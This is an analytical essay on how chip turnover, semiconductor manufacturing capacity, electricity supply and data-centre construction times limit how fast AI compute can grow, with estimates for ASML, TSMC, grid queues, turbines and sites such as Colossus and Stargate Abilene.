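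Advisor Perspectives puts H100 rents below $1 an hour in early 2026, which would be well inside that range. Zeoli gives $2.35 for one-year contracts in March 2026 and $2.75 on the spot market in September. Zeoli's higher figures are more believable, because SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in April that half the providers it asked had sold out of H100s and the similar H200s. Those rents still covered the H100's full cost.

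Zeoli's estimates support a weaker version of the three-year claim. An H100 bought in late 2023 would earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. But late 2023 was a time of shortage, when rents were above $8 an hour, and later buyers can't count on earning as much early on.

**Removal from service** tends to come much later. Google shut down the last P100s, an older Nvidia chip, in its cloud in September 2026, nine years after launch by Zeoli's count. Microsoft retired the V100 from its cloud after eight years. These figures overstate how long a typical chip stays with a large cloud company, because they run from a model's launch to the removal of its last chip, and many chips were bought later or removed earlier. However, chips can stay in use after they leave a large cloud. Sarı (2026), who tracks prices at 75 providers, still found chips from before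 2020 for rent in November 2026, at a median of $1.06 an hour.

Rental prices also show that a chip's service life depends on demand. The price of a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38% in five months, and in August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029. A boom in AI demand would give owners a reason to keep old chips longer, at least where they have enough power and space to run new ones as well.

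### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose the US capital stock grows by 2% a year and all new capital uses the latest technology. If existing capital in each of the three groups shrinks at its own rate, the share formula from the previous section implies that half the stock would be new after about 12 years and 90% after about 52. For industrial structures alone, the figures are 16 and 53 years.

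AI chips turn over far faster, mainly because the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* as of November 2026. No comparable measurement of retirements exists, so the table uses several assumed rates. A rate of 20% a year corresponds to an average life of five years, and 33% to three years.

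| Yearly growth in compute | Chips retired per year | Today's chips as a share of compute in two years | Time until half is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | None | 15% | 9 months |
| 2.6-fold | 20% | 10% | 7 months |
| 2.6-fold | 33% | 8% | 6 months |
| 2.2-fold | 20% | 14% | 8 months |
| No growth | 20% | 67% | 3.5 years |
| No growth | 33% | 51% | 2.1 years |

If AI compute keeps growing at its current rate, today's chips will provide about a tenth of it in two years. Whether chips last three years, five years or forever changes that figure by only a few percentage points. Unless growth stops, the dispute over how long chips last therefore has little bearing on how soon new chips provide most AI compute, though it matters a great deal to shareholders.

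Past sales support this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's quarterly figures put the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 at the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s. Even if owners had retired none of these chips, they would have made up only about 8% of the total two years later. The true share was probably slightly higher, because the early figures leave out some manufacturers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, on the grounds that they make little difference.

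Buyers of AI chips also switch to new models almost at once, as the formula assumes. Nvidia first sold its Blackwell chips in quantity in the last quarter of 2024. By the third quarter of 2025, they made up about 95% of the computing power it sold.

These figures measure computing power, so they give more weight to newer chips, which are more powerful. Older chips make up a larger share of the number of chips in use than of computing power. New chips also take weeks or months to install after they are sold, which delays the changeover by about as long. But if sales kept growing at this rate, a rule that applied only to new chips would still cover most AI compute within about a year.

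### When service life limits growth

Long service lives slow the replacement of old equipment but not the addition of new equipment. They can even help with additions, since an old power station can supply electricity to the factories that make parts for new ones.

Shorter equipment lives slow growth because more of each year's output has to replace retired chips. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, about 17% of new capacity replaces retired chips when their average life is five years, and 26% when it is three. Advisor Perspectives says that more than half of the large cloud companies' planned investment for 2026 replaces obsolete hardware, but it is counting lost value, and a chip that has lost most of its value can still compute at the same speed.

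If chip production stopped growing, service life would determine how large the stock could become. Factories that made the equivalent of 20 million H100s a year could sustain a stock of 60 million if chips lasted three years and 120 million if they lasted six.

A data centre that already uses all the electricity it can get cannot add chips without removing old ones. According to the specifications in Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's Blackwell B200 does about 2.7 times as much computing per watt as an A100 and 1.5 times as much as an H100. The owner of a data centre running A100s at its power limit could therefore nearly triple its computing power by replacing working A100s with B200s, without waiting for a larger grid connection. Such a site can add new chips only as fast as its owner is willing to retire old ones, which depends very little on the age at which chips break down.

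## How long it takes to expand chip production

New AI chips can replace or add to old ones only as fast as factories can make them. Chipmakers form a processor's circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon discs called wafers. Memory makers separately produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are then combined with the processor in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these steps delays the finished chip, and in 2026 supply was tight at all of them.

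### Lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It also sells immersion machines, which print the coarser layers. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines, and planned to raise both by 30% in 2027. It was still studying a further 30% increase in 2028, which would bring EUV capacity to about 110 machines a year.

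Delivery takes 12 to 18 months, according to a 2025 Epoch AI essay on lead times, but the wait may now be longer. By October 2026, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

ASML has still expanded quickly. It sold 113 new lithography machines of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, up from the 66 that James Sharp's *ASML* (2025) listed a year earlier. The 30% increases don't require new buildings, according to the summary of ASML's July investor call in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Parts and skilled workers are therefore more likely than floor space to limit ASML's output.

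When sales of chipmaking machines grow 30% a year, chip output can grow more slowly, because most of the machines in use are from earlier years. Suppose, for illustration, that chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026. Adding 65, 85 and 110 in successive years would expand that stock by 22% to 24% a year. Makers of phone processors and ordinary memory need many of those machines too.

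### Processors, memory and packaging

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest contract chipmaker and makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and AMD. Its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on TSMC's October investor call. Revenue is growing much faster, by about 44% in 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the same call. This is partly because customers pay far more for wafers made with the latest process, so revenue is a poor guide to how many wafers TSMC makes. Capacity for the newest process, which TSMC calls 2-nanometre, should more than double in 2027, but from a small base.

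SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. They build it from the same kind of memory that goes into phones and laptops, so making more HBM leaves fewer wafers for ordinary memory unless total output rises. StatementDog reports that ASML attributed 75% growth in its memory business to the expansion of both HBM and ordinary memory, and to new memory designs that need more lithography steps. Memory makers are therefore competing with TSMC for ASML's machines. They also depend on TSMC for some of the "base dies" at the bottom of HBM stacks, which TSMC makes with its heavily booked 3-nanometre process.

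Profit margins show how scarce memory has become. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was 68%. The IEA forecasts that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. This is plausible, because a memory plant started in 2026 would probably supply little before 2029 if it took as long as TSMC's plants do.

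Wei also said on the July call that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging method from Intel, since TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and could sell more of them if another company did some of the packaging. TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing and a few smaller items.

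Packages are also getting larger. 张 reports that TSMC already produces some with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. Larger packages hold more processors and memory, but each uses more packaging capacity, so the number of finished units can grow more slowly than packaging capacity.

### Getting more from existing plants

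The fastest way to make more AI chips is to give AI customers wafers that would have gone into other products. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, rose from $22 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $32 billion in the third, but most of that gain came from growth in TSMC's total sales, and little if any from phones. Smartphone revenue rose from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion over the same period, even as its share of the total fell from 26% to 21% and high-performance computing's share rose from 61% to 68%.

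Shifting existing capacity to AI chips can't sustain growth for long. If high-performance computing took all of TSMC's business, that category would be only about 1.5 times its current size. If computing power per wafer stayed the same, the increase would supply about five months of growth in AI compute at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. AI chips have more room to expand than this estimate implies, because the category also includes chips unrelated to AI. If AI chips used a third of the suitable wafers, taking the rest would supply about 14 months of growth.

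Chipmakers can also get more out of the equipment they have. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production, and it plans to close two plants that process older, smaller wafers and use the space to support advanced chips. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. Its revenue from service and upgrades was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.0 billion a year earlier.

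Epoch AI estimates that adding new tools to an existing plant takes about two years, including delivery, installation and the time needed to reach good output. The plant must have spare clean room, the filtered, dust-free space where chipmaking tools must stand. A long queue for machines can extend the timeline. If a chipmaker placed an order in December 2026 and ASML could not deliver until early 2029, the new tools would start adding to output about three years after the order. A company building a new plant would lose less time, because it can wait for the machines during construction.

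### Building a new plant

Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge plant takes four to five years. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up production. With permits and preparation included, this is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

Permitting is the least predictable part of expanding chip production. According to Epoch AI, US federal environmental reviews took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, though not every plant needs one and political pressure may now shorten them.

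Construction of US chip plants took about 2.5 years on average between 2010 and 2020. Contractors put up the building, known as the shell, and install the systems that supply it with clean air, power, water and gases.

Technicians can start installing tools once part of the clean room is ready. They have to connect and calibrate each one before it can process wafers.

**Yield improvement** comes last. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and engineers raise it by finding and fixing the causes of defects. A plant can be producing chips while still far from its full output of working chips, so estimates of lead time depend partly on what level of output counts as complete.

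TSMC's site in Arizona shows how these stages have gone in practice. The table sets the company's announced plans against the later dates.

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | December 2022 |
| First target for production | 2024 | 2026 |
| Later targets | 2025 | 2028, then second half of 2027 |
| First tools arrive | December 2022 | 2026 |
| Volume production | Last quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (expected) |
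| Time from announcement | About 4.5 years | About 4.7 years |

In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at the first plant to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. Production began slightly ahead of the new date. Builders had finished constructing the second plant by January 2026, according to SemiWiki's copy of that month's investor call, but TSMC expects to need at least another year and a half to install the tools and start volume production.

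The second plant also shows that a company can move faster when it has a reason to. TSMC brought production forward from 2028 because its American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. Wei said in April that the company had learned a lot in Arizona. Even so, the plant will start about a year later than TSMC first planned.

TSMC appears to build much faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. In October 2026, it announced another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. The comparison is unfair to Arizona because the Tainan plant will join an existing cluster and TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement. Still, experienced builders and nearby suppliers probably do speed up construction. TSMC's second plant in Japan will also make 3-nanometre chips and is due to start production in 2028.

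All these plants use processes that TSMC has already developed. Wei said in July that a new process takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production. TSMC plans trial production of its next process, A14, in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

### Why chipmakers don't build more

Long lead times prevent chip output from jumping when demand does, and TSMC had not already built enough plants, partly out of caution. A plant that opens in 2030 has to pay for itself over the following years, and if the AI boom has ended by then, TSMC will own expensive equipment it can't fully use.

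TSMC discounts what its customers say they need, because each has an incentive to ask for too much during a shortage. Wei joked in July that every customer was truthful, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC has sent staff to check whether American data centres will have the buildings and power to use the chips.

TSMC concluded that demand exceeded supply and expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, 박 reports. Suppliers' accounts of strong demand deserve some scepticism because they please investors, but TSMC's spending is better evidence. It invested $101 billion in the three years to 2025 and planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone. It had nearly 20 plants under construction by October, and in July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, without a fixed schedule. If a government or a group of AI companies guaranteed to buy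 the output, TSMC could risk starting more plants at once, but those plants would need machines that ASML is already struggling to supply.

### How much time AI labour could save

Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project designs, but calls these possibilities very speculative. The first Arizona plant took about a year to go from announcement to the start of construction, a little under two more years until the first tools arrived, and another two years to reach volume production. If AI halved the time before the tools arrived and changed nothing afterwards, the total would fall from about 4.5 years to a little over three.

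AI could do much of the paperwork for permits, but it could not shorten a public consultation whose length is set by law. It could help more with tool installation, because the shortage of skilled workers delayed the Arizona fab. AI could guide less experienced technicians through the work long before robots could do it alone. It could also help ASML's suppliers make parts faster, but only where labour limits their output.

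A newcomer to chipmaking may need more than money and willing workers. Elon Musk has proposed a large chip plant called Terafab, and TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, responded in April that there are "no shortcuts" in the business. By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but insisted on running any plant itself. If AI could acquire the know-how TSMC has built up over decades, that would remove one of the main obstacles for TSMC's competitors, but they would still need lithography machines.

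Yield improvement is harder to speed up because wafers take months to process. TSMC's inventory in the third quarter of 2026 was equal to 82 days of production costs. Dividing the value of unfinished work by the rate at which a factory completes it gives the average time the work spends inside, so if most of that inventory was unfinished wafers, a wafer takes roughly three months. (This is a crude estimate, since the inventory also includes materials and finished chips.)

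Engineers can test some steps separately, but they learn whether a change has improved the finished chip only after a wafer has been through the whole process, which takes 82 days. A ramp-up of one to two years therefore allows four to nine rounds of changes in sequence. AI could plan better experiments and run more of them in parallel, so that engineers need fewer rounds. If AI halved the number of rounds, ramp-up would still take six months to a year.

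## How long it takes to add electricity supply

New chips also need electricity, and a large AI site can draw a gigawatt (GW), about 0.2% of average US electricity consumption. To supply that from the grid, the local utility or grid operator first studies whether its network can carry the load. The customer then signs an agreement specifying which upgrades it must pay for. Someone has to build a substation with its transformers, and often a power station and transmission lines. Several of these steps can run in parallel, so the total wait is often closer to the duration of the longest step than to the sum of all the durations.

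### Studies and agreements

The most detailed US data on waits to join the grid covers power stations, which queue separately from data centres. Projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years since joining the queue, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). A typical project in the 2026 group applied in 2021, so a developer who applies today could wait more or less time.

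Developers usually spend more than three years of the wait getting a connection agreement. Under the older rules, grid operators studied projects one at a time and assumed that everything ahead in the queue would be built. But of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%, the American Public Power Association reports. Each withdrawal could change the upgrades that later projects needed, so operators had to repeat studies.

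Federal reforms adopted in 2023 moved grid operators towards studying projects in groups, and unpromising projects now leave sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024. Some operators are also using AI software to speed up the studies.

More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing a grid-connection agreement. About 536 GW of proposed capacity has a draft or signed agreement, so at that rate developers would build at most about 320 GW of it. Their schedules are even less reliable. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* counts nearly 600 GW of projects scheduled to deliver their first power in 2026, of which 95 GW were under construction.

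Hardly any of the time before a connection agreement is physically necessary, and Texas shows that different rules can shorten it. Since 2012, Texas has let power stations connect before the wider network is upgraded, provided they accept having their output reduced when lines are full. According to a bill summary on the website of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. The summary argues for extending this approach, so it may overstate the rule's effect. Texas also runs its own grid and has plenty of open land, which probably explain part of the difference.

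### Transformers

A data centre's substation needs power transformers to lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the data centre can use. A new power station needs generator step-up transformers to raise its output to transmission voltage. *Making the connection* (2025), a survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, found average lead times of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for step-up units in the second quarter of 2025. Both had fallen slightly since the previous quarter. Switchgear, which controls and disconnects circuits, took 44 weeks.

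Older lead times help to separate build time from time in the order queue. In 2010, American factories delivered large transformers 5 to 12 months after an order, according to a US Energy Department study cited in ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that the average lead time was still about 50 weeks in 2021. Even then, some customers must have waited for a production slot, so a year is a high estimate of the build time. By that estimate, the queue accounted for at least a year and a half of the 2025 wait.

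The build time for large transformers is hard to cut much further because manufacturers design them for particular projects and test each one. Manufacturers can shorten the queue by expanding production. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Wood Mackenzie expects the US shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, partly because weaker government support will mean fewer solar and wind farms.

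Reports from 2026 differ on how much the transformer shortage has eased. In May, pv magazine (2026) cited lead times of up to four years for high-capacity units. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports the research firm Rystad Energy's finding that waits for some products may already have peaked. Both could be right, since the longest lead times can remain high after the average has started to fall.

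### Gas turbines

Supplying a steady gigawatt from gas takes two or three of the largest turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of them. In the last quarter of 2025, GE Vernova saw its orders and reservations rise from 62 GW to 83 GW. They reached 100 GW in March 2026 and 116 GW in June, by which time the company was reserving deliveries for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. (A reservation holds a place in the production schedule and is not yet a firm order.)

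*Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that GE Vernova plans to expand its gas turbine manufacturing capacity from 20 GW a year to 30 GW a year in 2030. If its output rose evenly between those levels, it would work through the June backlog by about the end of 2030. That may be optimistic, because it shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter while signing contracts for 20 GW. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW and a wait of about three years.

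The companies' figures don't separate time in the queue from the time it takes to make a turbine. If a turbine takes a year and a half to make, a buyer who orders in December 2026 for delivery in mid-2031 spends three of the four and a half years in the queue. A buyer who waits three years spends half that time in the queue.

Turbine makers can expand their factories fairly quickly. Since 2025, Siemens Energy has added enough capacity to make about 30 more medium-sized turbines a year, while a new chip plant takes much longer to build. But turbine makers, like TSMC, are wary of overbuilding. An analyst quoted by Jaffe expects GE Vernova's expansion to depend on firm future orders. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity but says it isn't immediately seeking twice as many orders.

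Their caution began to look more reasonable in October, when GE Vernova's chief executive told investors that orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). One slow quarter is weak evidence of falling demand, since some buyers may not want a turbine that arrives in 2031. Long queues also attract competitors. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

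### Transmission lines

Transmission takes the longest to add. The IEA estimates that new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years. Most of that time is spent choosing a route, getting permits and settling disputes. For example, developers proposed the SunZia line, which runs about 900 kilometres from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006. They didn't begin building it until 2023, and planned to finish in 2026.

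The table puts these estimates together. The build times for transformers are upper limits, and the one for turbines is the assumption made above.

| Step | Total wait (years) | Queue, studies and permits | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection agreement for a power station | over 3 | nearly all | almost none |
| Power station, after the agreement | about 2 | some waiting for equipment | up to 2 |
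| Power transformer | 2.5 | at least 1.5 | up to 1 |
| Step-up transformer | 2.75 | at least 1.75 | up to 1 |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Transmission line | 5 to 15 | 2 to 12 | about 3 |

The step that delays a project most varies from project to project. A developer who applies to connect a gas plant in December 2026 might have an agreement by early 2030. If the plant's turbine doesn't arrive until mid-2031, faster grid studies wouldn't get the plant running any sooner. A solar farm needs no turbine, so faster studies could let it start years earlier, provided its transformers arrive in time.

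### Ways round the grid

Data-centre developers are considering on-site power because it lets them start without a grid connection. It usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, a one-gigawatt site can run about 700,000 H100s, which cost $28 billion at Zeoli's estimate of $40,000 each. If on-site power costs $100 per megawatt-hour and grid power costs $50, the site pays an extra $440 million a year. Waiting a year for the grid would postpone about $8 billion of rent after running costs, assuming 70% use and the one-year contract price of $2.35 per H100 per hour. The owner should therefore accept much more expensive electricity if it comes a year sooner.

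Gas is the most direct option for on-site power. The largest on-site turbines come from the same factories as those for power stations, so their buyers join the same queue. Smaller turbines and piston engines avoid that queue, but a gigawatt takes dozens of them and they generally burn more fuel per unit of electricity. Elon Musk's xAI used trailer-mounted turbines at its first data centre in Memphis in 2024 while it waited for more grid power. An on-site plant still needs a gas supply and permits for its emissions.

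Solar panels need no gas or turbines, but they take up a lot of land. If panels average 25% of their maximum output over a year, supplying a steady gigawatt requires at least 4 GW of panels, which would cover roughly 100 square kilometres. Batteries would have to supply about 16 gigawatt-hours to get through 16 hours without sun, and the site would still need another source for long cloudy spells. Combining solar with gas is easier, and it burns less fuel than gas alone.

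**Restarted power stations** already have a site and a grid connection. In September 2024, the power company Constellation announced that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019, and that it planned to finish in 2028. The cost is about $1,900 per kilowatt, which is cheap for nuclear power, but four years is no shorter than the wait for a turbine. Few closed plants are in good enough condition to restart, so restarts can't supply much of the growth.

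The quickest large source of supply may be capacity that already exists. Grids are built to meet demand in the few peak hours of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could serve 76 GW of new demand without new power stations if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%. For a data centre, that is equal to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. With a 1% cut, the estimate rose to 126 GW.

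The interruptions would last about two hours on average, so a data centre could cover many of them with batteries. It could also pause some training, although customers would notice if it paused a chatbot. The estimate covers generating capacity but not the limits of local lines, so a site next to a full substation would still have to wait for transformers.

Most US regions offer power stations a cheaper grid connection without guaranteed space on the network, according to *Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?* (2026). A plant connected this way can skip some upgrades but may have to cut its output when lines are crowded.

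### The United States and China

China adds generating capacity far faster than the United States. In 2024, China's capacity grew by about 430 GW, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration. China uses more than twice as much electricity, but its additions were nearly four times as large relative to consumption. These figures overstate how much supply China gained, because more than four fifths of its additions were solar and wind, which produce less electricity over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear plants running steadily.

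The institutional difference is clearest in long-distance lines. China's State Grid began building a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui in January 2016 and put it into operation in September 2019. The line can carry 12 GW, four times as much as SunZia. Construction took somewhat longer than the three years planned for SunZia, but the preparation was far shorter than SunZia's 17 years. Landowners and local governments have far more power to delay a line in the United States than in China, and matching China's pace would mean taking some of that power away.

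Equipment is also easier to get in Asia. CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for electrical manufacturers, puts lead times for large transformers at about 12 months in the Asia-Pacific region and up to 60 months in North America and Europe. China is among the countries with spare manufacturing capacity, according to Rystad. According to *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025), the United States was expected to import 80% of its large transformers in 2025. Yet it taxes imports and restricts the use of Chinese equipment in projects that claim certain tax credits, so part of the American wait for transformers results from its own policies.

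Much of the remaining difference comes from past demand. Wood Mackenzie estimates that US electricity use fell by 1% between 2010 and 2020, so utilities and manufacturers had little reason to keep spare capacity. China's use grew quickly over the same period, and its factories and construction crews were already working at scale when AI demand arrived. US capacity additions are now rising too. Enverus expects the 95 GW under construction to come online in 2026, which would be nearly double the capacity added in 2025.

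If the whole country matched Texas's two-year advantage, a typical American power station would take about three years from application to operation instead of five. Governments could make this change by rewriting the connection rules, without new technology. Gas plants would gain less, because new rules would not shorten the queue for turbines.

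## How long data centres take, and what that does to compute growth

A data centre can usually be built faster than the power plants and lines that supply it. Epoch AI measures construction times at the largest sites by comparing satellite images with permits and company statements. It records three dates for each site: when land clearing or construction starts, when the first building starts operating, and when the whole site, including its cooling, can draw 1 GW. Satellite images don't show when chips are switched on, so Epoch assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets its roof. If the images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch waits for evidence that the equipment has arrived before counting the building as operating.

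### Five sites due to reach a gigawatt in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that five American sites would reach 1 GW during 2026. The table compares the forecast with the latest figures in Epoch AI's database, from the end of November 2026. Those figures are for IT power, the power available to the computers alone. To estimate a site's total power, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. The dates in the third column use the same factors.

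| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Months since land clearing | IT power now (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January | March | 25 | 1,037 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | February | By mid-June | 15 | 1,246 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March | Not yet | – | 636 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May | Not yet | – | 676 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July | November | 29 | 824 |

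Three of the five sites reached a gigawatt, all later than forecast, by at most about four months. The other two, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus, would have only about 890 MW and 950 MW even with the higher factor of 1.4. Prometheus is close enough that it may already have reached a gigawatt, because Epoch's power estimates are off by a factor of more than 1.4 about a fifth of the time. Part of its shortfall also comes from a change in which buildings Epoch counts. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch removed six buildings from the site's total in April after learning that they weren't for the AI cluster.

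The date for Abilene is the least certain of the three. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* therefore estimates when they will be finished from how long an earlier building took. Such estimates can be too optimistic. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site's working capacity at 0.6 GW, but five days later Epoch cut that to about 0.3 GW because of a post by Oracle.

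Large sites start computing long before they reach a gigawatt. The first buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene were running about 16 months after land clearing began, and the first chips at Colossus 2 were running in less than eight months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that another 14 buildings there will start operating in March 2028, 22 months after their first foundations appeared.

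These are build times, and full lead times are longer. Going from buying land to delivering a data centre can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

At some sites, the buildings are now ready well before the power. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana had three complete buildings by September 2026, 21 months after land clearing began. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* forecasts that the site won't start operating until the end of 2028, when the local utility plans to finish two gas plants next door. At its Prometheus site, Meta put chips in large weatherproof tents to save time. Twelve of the tents looked complete in August, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that they were still waiting for their power plants, one of which isn't due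 until mid-2028. Faster construction would have done little to bring either group of buildings into use sooner.

### Why Colossus took 122 days

The best-known fast build is xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which the company completed in 122 days in 2024. Epoch AI says a project of that size usually takes about two years.

Colossus was fast mainly because xAI skipped two slow steps. It converted a closed Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to construct a building, and it brought in gas turbines on trailers rather than wait for all of its grid power. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* describes the result as a 300-megawatt facility built in 122 days, but 300 MW appears to be its later size. The first 100,000 H100s would have needed about 140 MW at 1.4 kilowatts each, and xAI took until February 2025 to double their number.

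xAI used the same method for Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse in March 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that 200 MW was running after six months and that xAI had secured enough power to deploy more than a gigawatt that quarter. Epoch's images show that the turbines weren't fully connected at the time. The first 200 MW or so started in October, and the site passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026. It was still the fastest of the five, but it took several months longer than those early reports suggested.

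On-site power doesn't always save time. The developer Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene within a year of starting to put them up, faster than any other project the research firm Cleanview has measured. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* reports that the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, and that later buildings fell behind schedule. New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, reached a gigawatt before Abilene. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres, including the gas plants but not the chips, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt. Cleanview puts the typical cost without gas plants at $9 billion to $11 billion.

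A company in a hurry can therefore get its first 100,000 chips running in four to eight months if it finds an empty industrial building and enough turbines. The supply of such buildings near a gas pipeline and a large substation is limited, so a 122-day build is a poor guide to how fast the whole industry could build.

### How many projects are late

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centre capacity planned for 2026 would not open that year. Sightline Climate (2026) counted 16 GW due in 2026 across about 140 large projects, but only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had been announced but not started. Because a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, Sightline said this capacity could still open in 2026 only if work sped up dramatically. About a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 was late.

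Sightline's analysts blamed the delays on shortages of power and equipment, and on local opposition. One analyst told Latitude Media (2026) that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline had found only nine cancellations, and that 2026 was still on course to beat 2025's record of nearly 6 GW.

A second warning came in April from SynMax, which tracks construction sites with satellites and thermal drones. The Financial Times reported its finding that almost 40% of US projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites* says the projects, which included some for Microsoft and OpenAI, would miss their deadlines by more than three months, a forecast based on how far construction had got. According to PYMNTS's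 *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*, SynMax also found that developers had not started building 60% of the projects due in 2027.

The companies denied that they were behind, but at least one company's public schedule looks too optimistic. Oracle said in June that it would deliver OpenAI's New Mexico site in the first half of 2027. By then the state land office had refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross public land, and federal regulators had opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site to have its first power in 2029.

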